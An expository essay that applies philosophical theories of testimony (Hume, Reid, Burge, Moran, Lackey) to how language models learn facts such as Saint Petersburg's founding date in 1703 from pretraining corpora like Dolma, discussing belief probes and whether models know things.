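# Knowledge a language model takes from its training text, treated as testimony

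## Testimony, and how a language model learns from text

Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. People today know the date because they read it in a history book or heard it from a teacher, through a chain of reports that goes back to people who watched the first fortress go up or kept records of the work. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give the date. It learned the date from its corpus, the collection of text its developers trained it on, most of which was written by people. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about what makes a person's belief in such reports reasonable. Whether their answers also apply to the model depends partly on what those answers require of a believer and partly on how training works.

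### Testimony and the right to believe it

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people say or write that others can come to believe on their word, including testimony in court. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. Testimonial justification is whatever makes it reasonable to believe something because someone said it. If the reader of the history book has any justification for her belief, it is of this kind, while an archaeologist who dated the fortress from its timbers would have another kind.

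Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony, which matters for a training corpus because many of its writers had no particular reader in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main definitions. C. A. J. Coady (1992) requires that the statement be evidence for the claim, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to make it truly, and that it address people who need evidence on an open question. Peter Graham (1997) replaces most of these conditions with conditions on what the speaker intends and believes, so an incompetent speaker can still testify. Elizabeth Fricker (1995) puts no restriction on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey (2008) counts as testimony both what a speaker reasonably intends to convey and what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker to convey. Suppose someone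 with no competence in Russian history answers a question on a web forum by giving the year as 1712. Coady's definition excludes the post, while Fricker's includes it. The second part of Lackey's definition is hard to apply when the hearer is a model, because it is unclear what "reasonably takes" could mean. A broad definition suits a corpus best because it covers unreliable writers as well as reliable ones.

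A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its source that removes the justification for believing the claim. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, an optometrist warns a patient that her vision will be unreliable for some hours. On the way home she seems to see a puppy in a field. Because of the warning, she isn't justified in believing that it is a puppy, even if her vision has already recovered. The reader of the history book meets a defeater if she finds a different year in another reference work, or learns that the book is a novel. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, for example if the year in the other reference work turns out to be a misprint, which is why the theories refer to *undefeated* defeaters.

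An entitlement, as the philosopher Tyler Burge uses the word, is a right to believe something even if one cannot state or grasp what supports the belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reserves "justification" for cases in which the believer is aware of the entitlement. For example, a child may be entitled to believe her father when he tells her the date, even if she cannot say why she should trust him.

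Reductionism is the view that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if she has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the source reliable, and has no undefeated reason for doubt. It is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives the report, remembers how past reports turned out and infers that this one is probably true. The view descends from David Hume's *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume traced all trust in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He thought that people mostly remember well, incline towards the truth and feel shame when caught lying, but that we know this only from experience. Trust therefore comes in degrees. A kind of report that has always matched the facts amounts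 to proof, while one that has matched them unevenly gives only probability. Few philosophers now hold Hume's full position. Most of those who require the hearer to have reasons do not require enough checked cases to support the whole inference.

Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. On this view, our reader would reason that the book gives 1703, that most of what people report is true, and so that Peter probably founded the city in 1703.

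Local reductionists hold that a hearer's reasons for believing testimony must concern this source on this occasion. When a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer can rely on his record, because she has seen the pets he told her about before. A date from three centuries ago is harder to check, though the reader might have found the same author right about streets and buildings she could visit.

Anti-reductionism, also called non-reductionism, holds that a hearer may believe what is said unless there is reason for doubt. A reader therefore needs no prior case for an author's reliability, though some anti-reductionists add that she must stay alert to reasons for doubt. An early proponent was Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume. In 1764 he argued that trust in other people's word is innate, since it is strongest in childhood, before experience could have earned it, and experience then restrains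 it. Anti-reductionists commonly liken testimony to perception as a basic source of justification. Reid accepted the likeness only in part, because we rely on a person's authority when we believe testimony but not when we believe our senses.

Hybrid views take something from each side. Fricker has defended one in which adults need positive reasons to accept testimony but young children do not. In Lackey's version, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer must have enough reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational. A reader's care is therefore not enough if the author was guessing.

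### How training turns text into weights

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how text shapes those weights. Developers first cut every document into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in a run of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A formula called the loss then measures how badly the prediction fitted the document:

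L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the tokens of the training text. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703", and the year is a single token. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the model gives "1703" a probability of 0.001, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. An optimization algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change and moves on to more text. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and it often uses corpora of trillions of words.

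After training, the model has the weights but not the documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it can produce from the weights without looking anything up. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. A page fetched this way is a new source that the user may be able to open, whereas the founding date in the weights comes with no such page.

The formula has no term for truth. If 95 of every 100 documents that reach this point in the sentence continue with 1703 and five continue with 1712, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two years probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, whichever year is right. Hume also weighed instances on one side against instances on the other, but the likeness is superficial. His instances were occasions on which someone had compared a report with the fact, while pretraining compares reports only with the model's predictions of them.

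Training a model to predict words can teach it to do more than predict words. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but the network formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's moves changed too. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accepts this result but limits how far it applies. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, so the sequence contains all the information needed to recover it. Text about the world is seldom that complete, and a model cannot recover information from it that no writer included.

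### What the corpus holds

Commercial developers disclose little about their corpora, so the best evidence comes from open ones. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released *Dolma*, an English corpus of about three trillion tokens, and documented how they built it. They followed earlier recipes as far as these were known, but left out a collection of copyrighted books that other developers had used. The mix was as follows, with shares calculated from their token counts.

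| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81% |
| GitHub | computer code | 210 | 411 | 13% |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia, Wikibooks | encyclopedic text | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

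Encyclopedias and books, where a careful person would look up a founding date, make up about 0.3% of the tokens. Reddit supplies more than eight times as many. The web pages also contain plenty of sound history, alongside shop listings, sermons, fan fiction and travel blogs, and much of this is not testimony by any definition.

Soldaini and colleagues began with about 200 terabytes of raw material and kept 11 for the corpus. For web pages, the first pass kept those that a classifier scored as English and deleted paragraphs that recur on many pages, such as menus and headers. Together these steps removed 84.2% of the data. Later rules removed paragraphs that do not end in punctuation and sentences that a classifier marked as hateful or obscene. The team also scored how closely each page resembles Wikipedia, and 49.6% of the content fell into the lowest group, but they chose not to filter by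 this score. None of these steps tests whether a sentence is true, so a fluent, well-punctuated page that gives the wrong year passes. The rules about form are usually called "quality filters", a term Soldaini and colleagues object to because readers may take it as a judgement of how informative the text is.

### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it learns to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. For some tasks, an automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code, replaces the rater.

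Reynolds helps explain how these additions differ in their contact with the facts. A rater's approval is itself a fact, and training can make a model track it closely without making the model's statements about the world more accurate. Accuracy should improve where raters have evidence on the point. A rater who looks up the founding of Saint Petersburg before ranking two answers checks them against the facts, unlike one who just prefers the more confident answer. Automatic checks do better because they detect errors against an independent standard, and those errors change the weights. But they apply only to what the checker covers, and only while it runs. Reynolds remarks that a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker still cannot confirm whether today's figure is right.

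Post-training can also change what a model states without any new observation of the thing described. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied what two openly documented models, Pythia and OLMo 2, say about their own minds. The study collected about 90,000 continuations, following both models through 66 pretraining checkpoints and OLMo 2 through three stages of post-training. Training on example responses made first-person talk *as an AI* the default, and training on preferences then suppressed the other things the model would affirm about itself. The answers still shifted with the framing of the question and did not vary with the model's internal state. Self-description is an unusual topic, and the result does not carry over directly to dates and places, but it does mean that a model's answer may be settled because of post-training rather than agreement among the writers in the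 corpus.

### Two questions about justification

The founding date is passed on twice, first from the writers to the model in training, and then from the model to the user in conversation. The first step raises the question of whether the model is justified by its corpus in giving 1703. Here the model is in the position of the hearer in the philosophers' examples. The second step raises the question of whether the user is justified in believing the model, which is now in the position of the speaker. An argument that a chatbot cannot be a proper witness therefore doesn't settle whether the people who wrote its corpus were good witnesses.

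It is disputed whether training counts as accepting testimony at all, but a model's statements can be assessed without settling that. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs, yet it still assesses their outputs by whether the force of a statement matches the warrant the system has for it. By this standard a model may state flatly that Paris is the capital of France, but not that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday if it has no tracking data. We then need to establish what warrant a corpus can supply. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, conjectures that when a model answers immediately, it is usually because human texts such as Wikipedia gave that answer and training favoured those texts, not because the model weighed the evidence itself. If so, the warrant for such an answer depends almost entirely on what the writers knew and how much of it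 survived training. Reynolds adds that the text must carry the effects of corrections people made by looking at the facts, and that training must preserve those effects. Descent from human writing is not enough, because a model could descend just as directly from propaganda.

A separate literature asks whether a model's statements to its users count as testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that a machine cannot testify: that a testifier must have intentions, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust and not merely rely on. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates with no other human directly involved and that strike the hearer much as a person's would. Sparrow et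 al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, see the problem as one of accountability. They argue that asserting something is an action, so machines that cannot be responsible for their actions cannot answer for their claims either. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) suggests that people already treat chatbots as informants, since they argue with them, cite them and get annoyed when they evade a question. The issue has practical importance because, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, these systems often replace search engines and give both personal and highly specialized advice.

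The two questions can have different answers. Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", since nobody is making a statement, but allows that a passenger who learns this keeps her grounds for believing them. A chatbot's user might be in a similar position. If she has checked a few hundred of its answers about her own town by walking around it, she has reasons for belief that Hume would recognize, whatever one decides about the model. Conversely, a user who has just caught the model inventing a quotation has little justification for believing its next answer, even if that answer is well supported, because she now has a defeater, a reason to doubt what it tells her.

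The second question depends partly on the first. Some philosophers hold that a hearer takes over the speaker's evidence, and on that view a model with no support for 1703 has none to pass on. Even a user who relies only on the model's track record has checked only some of its answers. To expect the next answer to be right, about a city she has never visited, she needs some idea of why the earlier ones were right. The model has no first-hand access to the city either, so the explanation has to include the people who wrote about it.

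## How far pretraining resembles believing what one reads

When someone learns the founding date of Saint Petersburg from a history book, she reads the sentence, recognizes it as the author's claim, judges (perhaps without noticing) that the author is trustworthy, believes the claim, and can recall it later. Pretraining also starts with the sentence and ends with a model that can give the date, but the steps in between are different enough that some critics deny the model has come to believe anything.

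### From the sentence to the answer

A reader might see a sentence once or twice, in a book she chose for a reason. In pretraining, a model processes the sentence along with the text around it, and may later process hundreds of similar sentences from other sites.

To treat the sentence as testimony, the reader also has to recognize that someone is asserting it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that this makes no difference to a bare model. In his examples, a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a user, the first answer concerns the real world, the second an imaginary one, and the third hardly anything. To the model, he says, all three are just likely continuations. The training formula does treat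 them alike, but it doesn't follow that the trained network does, because a network that can tell a history from a fantasy novel will predict both better.

A reader may next ask whether the author is likely to be right, but pretraining has no step at which the model accepts or rejects a sentence. The model can still give true answers. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, conjectures that a model's immediate answers come from human texts, and he compares the process to a weighted vote among those texts. Answers get more weight if they are relevant to the question and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in post-training. If 30 pages give the correct year, 1703, and six others give six different years, the vote comes out right even though nobody examined the evidence. It fails if most writers make the same mistake.

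Evans points out that people are often in a similar position, since many can state Fermat's Last Theorem but few have gone through the proof. He calls the account speculative and notes that a vote cannot explain how models solve simple arithmetic problems that appear in no document. He was writing about models of the GPT-4 generation. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes it more likely that the reasoning determines the answer, but reasoning about a founding date still has to start from what people reported.

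Someone who reads a date, such as 1703, can usually recall it without the author's wording. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, ask whether models do anything comparable or are "Blockheads". The name comes from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which answers every question by looking up a stored reply. Models can reproduce long stretches of their training text, but they also blend patterns from it into new text. A model that answers 1703 to a question nobody has worded that way before has done more than find a matching string.

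### Predicting a sentence and accepting it

The training signal rewards a model for predicting what people write. To see when this leads to the truth, suppose that the network in effect estimates what kind of source it is dealing with. The probability of a next word *w* is then

P(w | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(w | source, context)

where the sum runs over the kinds of source that could have produced the text so far. Say that a passage ending "Saint Petersburg was founded in" comes from a reference work with probability 0.7 and from a forum with probability 0.3, and that 99% of the reference works and 80% of the forum posts continue with 1703. The best prediction gives 1703 a probability of 0.693 + 0.24, or about 0.93. The actual date affects this figure only through the habits of the writers. Prediction and truth therefore coincide where most writers know the fact, mean to state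 it and have some occasion to mention it, as they do with the founding dates of large cities.

The best prediction can differ from the truth when any of these conditions fails. A popular misconception may appear in more documents than its correction. A novelist may move the founding of the city to another century. Some truths, such as that Peter the Great had two elbows, are so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down. Context can also make an error the better prediction. If a school essay has already got three dates wrong, the fourth is likely to be wrong too, and a network with the right year stored in its weights would still lower its loss by predicting an error.

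Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, describe next-token training as practice in showing that strings belong to a language. The program removes the last token of a string and trains the network to supply it, then does the same with the token before, and so on back to the start. A trained model "accepts" a string if its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is lower than the model's typical perplexity on text outside the training set. For example, suppose each of the eight words in "Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703" is one token, and the first seven add 0.5 each to the loss. If the model gives 1703 a probability of 0.95, the sentence's perplexity is about 1.6. If the false date 1712 replaces it and has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is about 2.3. If the typical figure is 8, the model accepts both sentences,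 because acceptance only means that a sentence is normal English, which a false sentence can be.

### Whether anyone has to be speaking to the model

Few of the people who wrote about Saint Petersburg meant to inform a language model. How much this matters depends on how a speaker's words give a hearer reason to believe something.

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. For example, a guide who tells a visitor that the city dates from 1703 gives the visitor a right to complain if it doesn't. Edward Hinchman's version of the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, requires the hearer to recognize three intentions in the speaker: that the hearer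 gain a reason to believe the claim, that the hearer recognize this intention, and that the reason come directly from recognizing it. Supporters of the view argue that such a reason cannot be evidence, because an assurance has to be intended, while a fingerprint shows that someone was in the room whatever that person intended.

Pretraining meets none of Hinchman's conditions. The people who wrote the training text had no intentions towards the model, and an algorithm that adjusts weights does not recognize intentions. But children typically cannot recognize such layered intentions until they are five or six, according to research that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, and they learn from what their parents tell them long before that. So a learner that fails the conditions may still get justification from what others say.

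Moran's own version may not exclude the model merely because nobody addressed it. Hinchman and Benjamin McMyler reserve the special reason for the person addressed. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, shows that Moran does not. Only the person addressed may complain, but anyone who knows that the speaker has exposed herself to complaint has the same reason to think she can back up her claim. Graham compares this to speed limits, which only the police can enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others to keep to them. Someone who finds an encyclopedia in a skip can likewise rely on it because its publishers were answerable to its subscribers. But she has to understand that somebody gave an assurance. Pretraining involves no such understanding, so Moran's view also excludes the model, though for a different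 reason from Hinchman's.

The rival view holds that a speaker's words are evidence for anyone who comes across them. Jennifer Lackey supports it with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears a man telling his friend that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the friend does and is as good at judging what people say. The friend's belief seems no better justified than hers, which suggests that the speaker's assurance to the friend adds no justification.

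A historian can use a private diary as evidence even though it is addressed to nobody. If a carpenter's diary records the start of work on the fortress, the historian may even prefer it to an official proclamation, because the carpenter had nobody to impress. Lackey's definition of testimony covers the entry, provided that a reader can reasonably take it to convey the fact. C. A. J. Coady also treats testimony as a kind of evidence, but his definition, taken strictly, excludes diaries because they have no addressee.

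Moran objects that evidence loses its value when someone produces it deliberately. A detective stops relying on a cigarette butt once he learns that it was planted, and speakers likewise choose their words to influence belief. Graham replies that this depends on the person's motive, since someone can also leave evidence to help the finder. A corpus contains both evidence meant to mislead and evidence meant to help, such as a hotel's page that exaggerates the age of its building and a museum's page that corrects the date.

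Lackey's wider theory also suits a learner that has only words to go on. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher tells her class, from a sound textbook, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe this, but her pupils can come to know it from her. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of *Learning from Words*, the lesson is that a person's testimony is a source of knowledge because she is reliable as a speaker, not because she is reliable as a believer. A learner from text would then not need access to the writers' minds.

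Testimonial reliabilists go further and hold that the hearer's justification consists in the reliability of the processes that produced the belief, which can include how the speaker arrived at her statement and how the hearer came to accept it. Neither process requires anyone to address the learner. A model could therefore meet this standard if careful people wrote the relevant documents and training reliably preserved what they found out.

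One objection to some forms of reliabilism is especially relevant to models. Suppose you hear about traffic on two roads from two strangers, one reliable and the other not, and you can't tell which is which. Some reliabilists must say that you are justified in believing only the reliable one, which seems arbitrary from your point of view. A model could be in that position across much of its corpus. Lackey avoids the problem by also requiring the hearer to have some reasons for trust, but then we would have to show that a model has such reasons.

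### Trust without choice and words without experience

A model cannot skip a training document the way a reader can close a book she doesn't trust. This difference is smaller than it looks, because people often believe what they hear without deciding to, and young children do so constantly. A more serious worry is that a learner who takes in everything is insensitive to reasons for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him but does not come to know it, because he would have believed it whatever the evidence against it.

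Pretraining resembles Quinn in that it adjusts the weights towards every document. It differs in that one page giving 1712 barely changes the model's probabilities if thousands give 1703. The outcome therefore does respond to contrary testimony, but it may depend mainly on the amount, whereas a sensible reader would care more about who was speaking.

Critics also object that a model trained only on text has no experience of what the text describes. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus becomes good at predicting their messages, but Bender and Koller argue that it never learns what the words mean, because it has never been to the surface. Gomes and Shyam answer that knowledge of a thing does not require direct contact with it. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird,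 who holds that existing knowledge is evidence and can support further knowledge without new observation. People have written down the results of centuries of observation and experiment, and the octopus could learn from those.

They are clearly right about 1703, since nobody alive saw the city founded and the reader depends on written records too. But Bird's principle applies to someone who already knows something. The reader has crossed rivers and seen buildings go up, so she can connect the book with what she knows and notice if it describes something impossible. A text-only model would have to get even its first piece of knowledge from text, which Bender and Koller say cannot happen. Training on photographs gives many current models another source of evidence, although people chose and captioned most of the photographs.

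### Libraries and librarians

Pretraining may be more like stocking a library than like reading. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", a means of passing on what people know, like a printing press. Shanahan similarly compares them to an encyclopedia. Wikipedia contains the knowledge that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it *knows* this only in a figurative sense.

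Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the comparison of language models to libraries against the objection that libraries do not write new sentences. They distinguish basic meaning, which only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can give to words, from derivative meaning, which copies inherit. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because of its causal link to the original. The individual words in a model's new sentences inherit their meaning in much the same way. Each sentence as a whole is meaningful because the model's output depends on its training text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

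A sentence can derive its meaning from human writing without being anyone's testimony. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that swaps names in sentences and turns a true statement about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is meaningful, but no writer ever claimed it. If a language model only passes on meaning from its training text, as a library does, some of its output is likewise no writer's testimony.

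Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give only true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although probably no one in the corpus had used it for him. The reference might come from the people who rated the model's answers, from its developers, from the user or from whoever reads the text. Lederman and Mahowald find readers the most promising source, but if readers can supply the reference, it is hard to explain why letters formed by chance when wind blows over sand do not refer to anything.

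A simpler explanation is that the model *intends* the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore treat the example as some evidence that models have beliefs. The evidence is modest, because it consists of one conversation and a second task, naming parts of newly made pictures, that Lederman and Mahowald assume models can do. It also concerns a name the model had just made up, and a model could invent a name without believing everything in its training text.

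### What it would take to believe or know

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people how far they agreed with each definition. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and "disagree" means 1 or 2.

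| Definition of knowledge | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true claim and all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true claim, with a source in the training data or sound reasoning to support it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
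| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | Belief in a true claim, caused only by aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Successful prediction | Probable true belief in the claim and in relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

The third definition may have scored low partly because of its wording. It is meant to capture Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief and other parts. But Williamson also holds that only truths can be known, and the version for models leaves that out. The virtue definition did well in both groups, and it is the hardest for pretraining to satisfy because the training objective does not aim at truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a claim to the documents it came from and checking whether the network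 distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was tested against some of the definitions. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the first definition the model did not know that they are. It passed on the second, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals, and on the fifth, because the rule about eggs is nearly always right. Many people would give the same four answers, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't know what a platypus is, so the first definition is probably too strict for people as well.

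When asked whether language models know anything *now*, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could know things *in theory*, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The samples were small, about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and the answers date from 2024. They still suggest that many of the doubters objected to the models of that time rather than to the idea that a machine could know things.

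Four of the five definitions require belief, and Fierro and colleagues start from a thin notion of it, as high confidence in a claim relative to the alternatives. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts words, an instance of the redescription fallacy. They point out that people were shaped by selection for reproduction and still track the truth in some areas. To test whether a network does too, researchers use probes, small separate models meant to detect from the network's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true while processing it.

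Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling such a representation a belief, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy**: the representation is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence**: it is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
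- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use**: the model relies on it in producing its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse in the expected way.

Early results were mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had scored over 80% on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negations. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wordings. This is weak evidence against uniformity. Both results may be due to limits of the probes as much as limits of the models.

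Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with *reasonableness*, meaning how well a model's training data support its beliefs. Developers control that data, so they could give a model terrible beliefs that were reasonable on its evidence, as researchers now do on a small scale when they implant false claims through further training. Herrmann and Levinstein kept accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain success better. That makes sense for detecting beliefs, but theories of testimony concern whether a belief is justified. A reader misled by a careful-looking book may be justified in believing the wrong date, 1712, while someone who guesses the right one, 1703, is not. A model's belief about Saint Petersburg could likewise meet all four standards without being justified.

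## Trust by default in a learner that cannot examine its sources

During pretraining, a model cannot check who wrote a page or how the writer knew. Anti-reductionists hold that justified belief in testimony does not require such checks. On their view, a child who hears from her mother that Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 may simply believe it. If checks were required, a base model would have very little justified belief from testimony. But anti-reductionists disagree about what entitles the child to believe her mother, and a model might meet some of their conditions and fail others.

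### The case for trusting first

Thomas Reid thought that people have two matching natural tendencies, to tell the truth and to believe what others say. Each would be useless without the other, because it would be dangerous to believe habitual liars and pointless to tell the truth if nobody listened.

Reid also argued that without this trust we would believe very little, because most people could not find reasons for "the thousandth part of what is told them". Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, sets out the argument that later philosophers built on this remark. The argument is that we mostly lack reasons for accepting testimony, and the reasons we do have are usually too weak to justify our beliefs. Yet many of these beliefs are justified, so accepting testimony without reasons must be justified too. Faulkner rejects the first two steps. A patient may accept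 a doctor's diagnosis without thinking about it, but she already believes that doctors are credible about illness and that the man in the surgery is a doctor. If she learns that he forged his qualifications, she will look for a second opinion, which shows that those beliefs were among her reasons. This is a good reply for adults, but a two-year-old has not yet had time to learn which kinds of speaker to trust.

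Tyler Burge gave default trust its best-known formulation in *Content Preservation* (1993). By his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that she can understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument behind it:

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because producing it takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
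2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs in normal conditions and correct their mistakes.
3. Intelligible speech is therefore a sign of truth, though other evidence can outweigh it.

The obvious difficulty is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so even a shrewd liar is not fully rational. Unless a hearer has special grounds for suspicion, she may presume that the speaker is fully rational.

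Graham accepts the principle but not this defence of it. Things often fail to perform their functions reliably. A rabbit's alarm system exists to detect danger, but it may go off mostly when there is none. People learn much of what they report through perception, and by 2003 Burge himself no longer claimed that perception *must* be reliable. In *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, Graham instead explains the reliability of testimony by ordinary facts about human society. People tell the truth to their children and collaborators, they want a good reputation, and others disapprove if they lie.

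Burge's argument supports default trust in any intelligible text in a corpus that has a rational author. On Graham's account, a text deserves trust if pressures like these acted on its writer. They act on someone writing a signed encyclopedia article but may not act on an anonymous poster.

A model in training cannot exert one of these pressures, because it cannot stop reading a source that has misled it the way a person can stop visiting a website. Graham follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in arguing that assertion survives because it gives hearers true beliefs often enough. If it never did, hearers would stop believing assertions and speakers would have no reason to keep making them. Reynolds makes a related point, that training on text preserves the effects of earlier coordination between speakers and hearers but not the coordination itself.

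### What children can and cannot show

A three-year-old has not checked enough of her parents' reports to have independent grounds for trusting them. If she is still justified in believing, on their word, that milk comes from cows, such grounds are not necessary. A reductionist can insist that she is not justified, but would then have to say the same about most of what small children seem to know. The child also could not assess her parents before trusting them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* (Diller, 2014) cites Michael Dummett's argument that people learn a first language and acquire beliefs from testimony together, so she would have no language in which to make the assessment.

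A base model is in a similar position, because it learns English and the founding date from the same text. The argument from children therefore answers one objection to the model, that it never had reasons for trust. It does not show that every learner without reasons is justified, and children have other resources. According to Graham's *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, children start out credulous but soon develop filters. A 16-month-old pays more attention to a speaker who calls a cup a "dog" than to one who labels it correctly, and an 18-month-old may correct the mistake. Three- and four-year-olds are less ready to believe a speaker who sounds unsure or has been wrong before. Children learn to check whether a story hangs together later. None of these filters has to involve conscious judgement, so we can't rule them out in a neural network just because its processing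 is automatic.

Children's earliest filter on what they are told works because they can see the thing being described, such as a cup. A model trained only on text can compare a sentence with other sentences but not with the thing it describes.

### Content presented as true

Burge's principle applies to content that someone presents as true, so in a training corpus it covers encyclopedia entries and most news reports but not novels. Graham's restatement also requires the hearer, in this case the model, to represent that content *as* a claim that something is so.

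A network at the start of training cannot meet the second condition, because it has to learn to recognize claims from the same documents that contain them. Later it may well be able to tell a history from a novel. The entitlement could then cover text used late in training, but only if training on a claim also counts as accepting it. A model can learn that writers often make a claim without believing it itself.

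Cleaning the corpus can make claims harder to recognize. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) explains that Burge separates the fast, automatic comprehension of words from interpretation, which uses knowledge of the context to settle who a name refers to or whether a remark is ironic. If a banner identifies a site as satire, a rule like Dolma's, which removes paragraphs that recur across pages, may delete the banner and leave the articles.

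### A capacity for truth or for prediction

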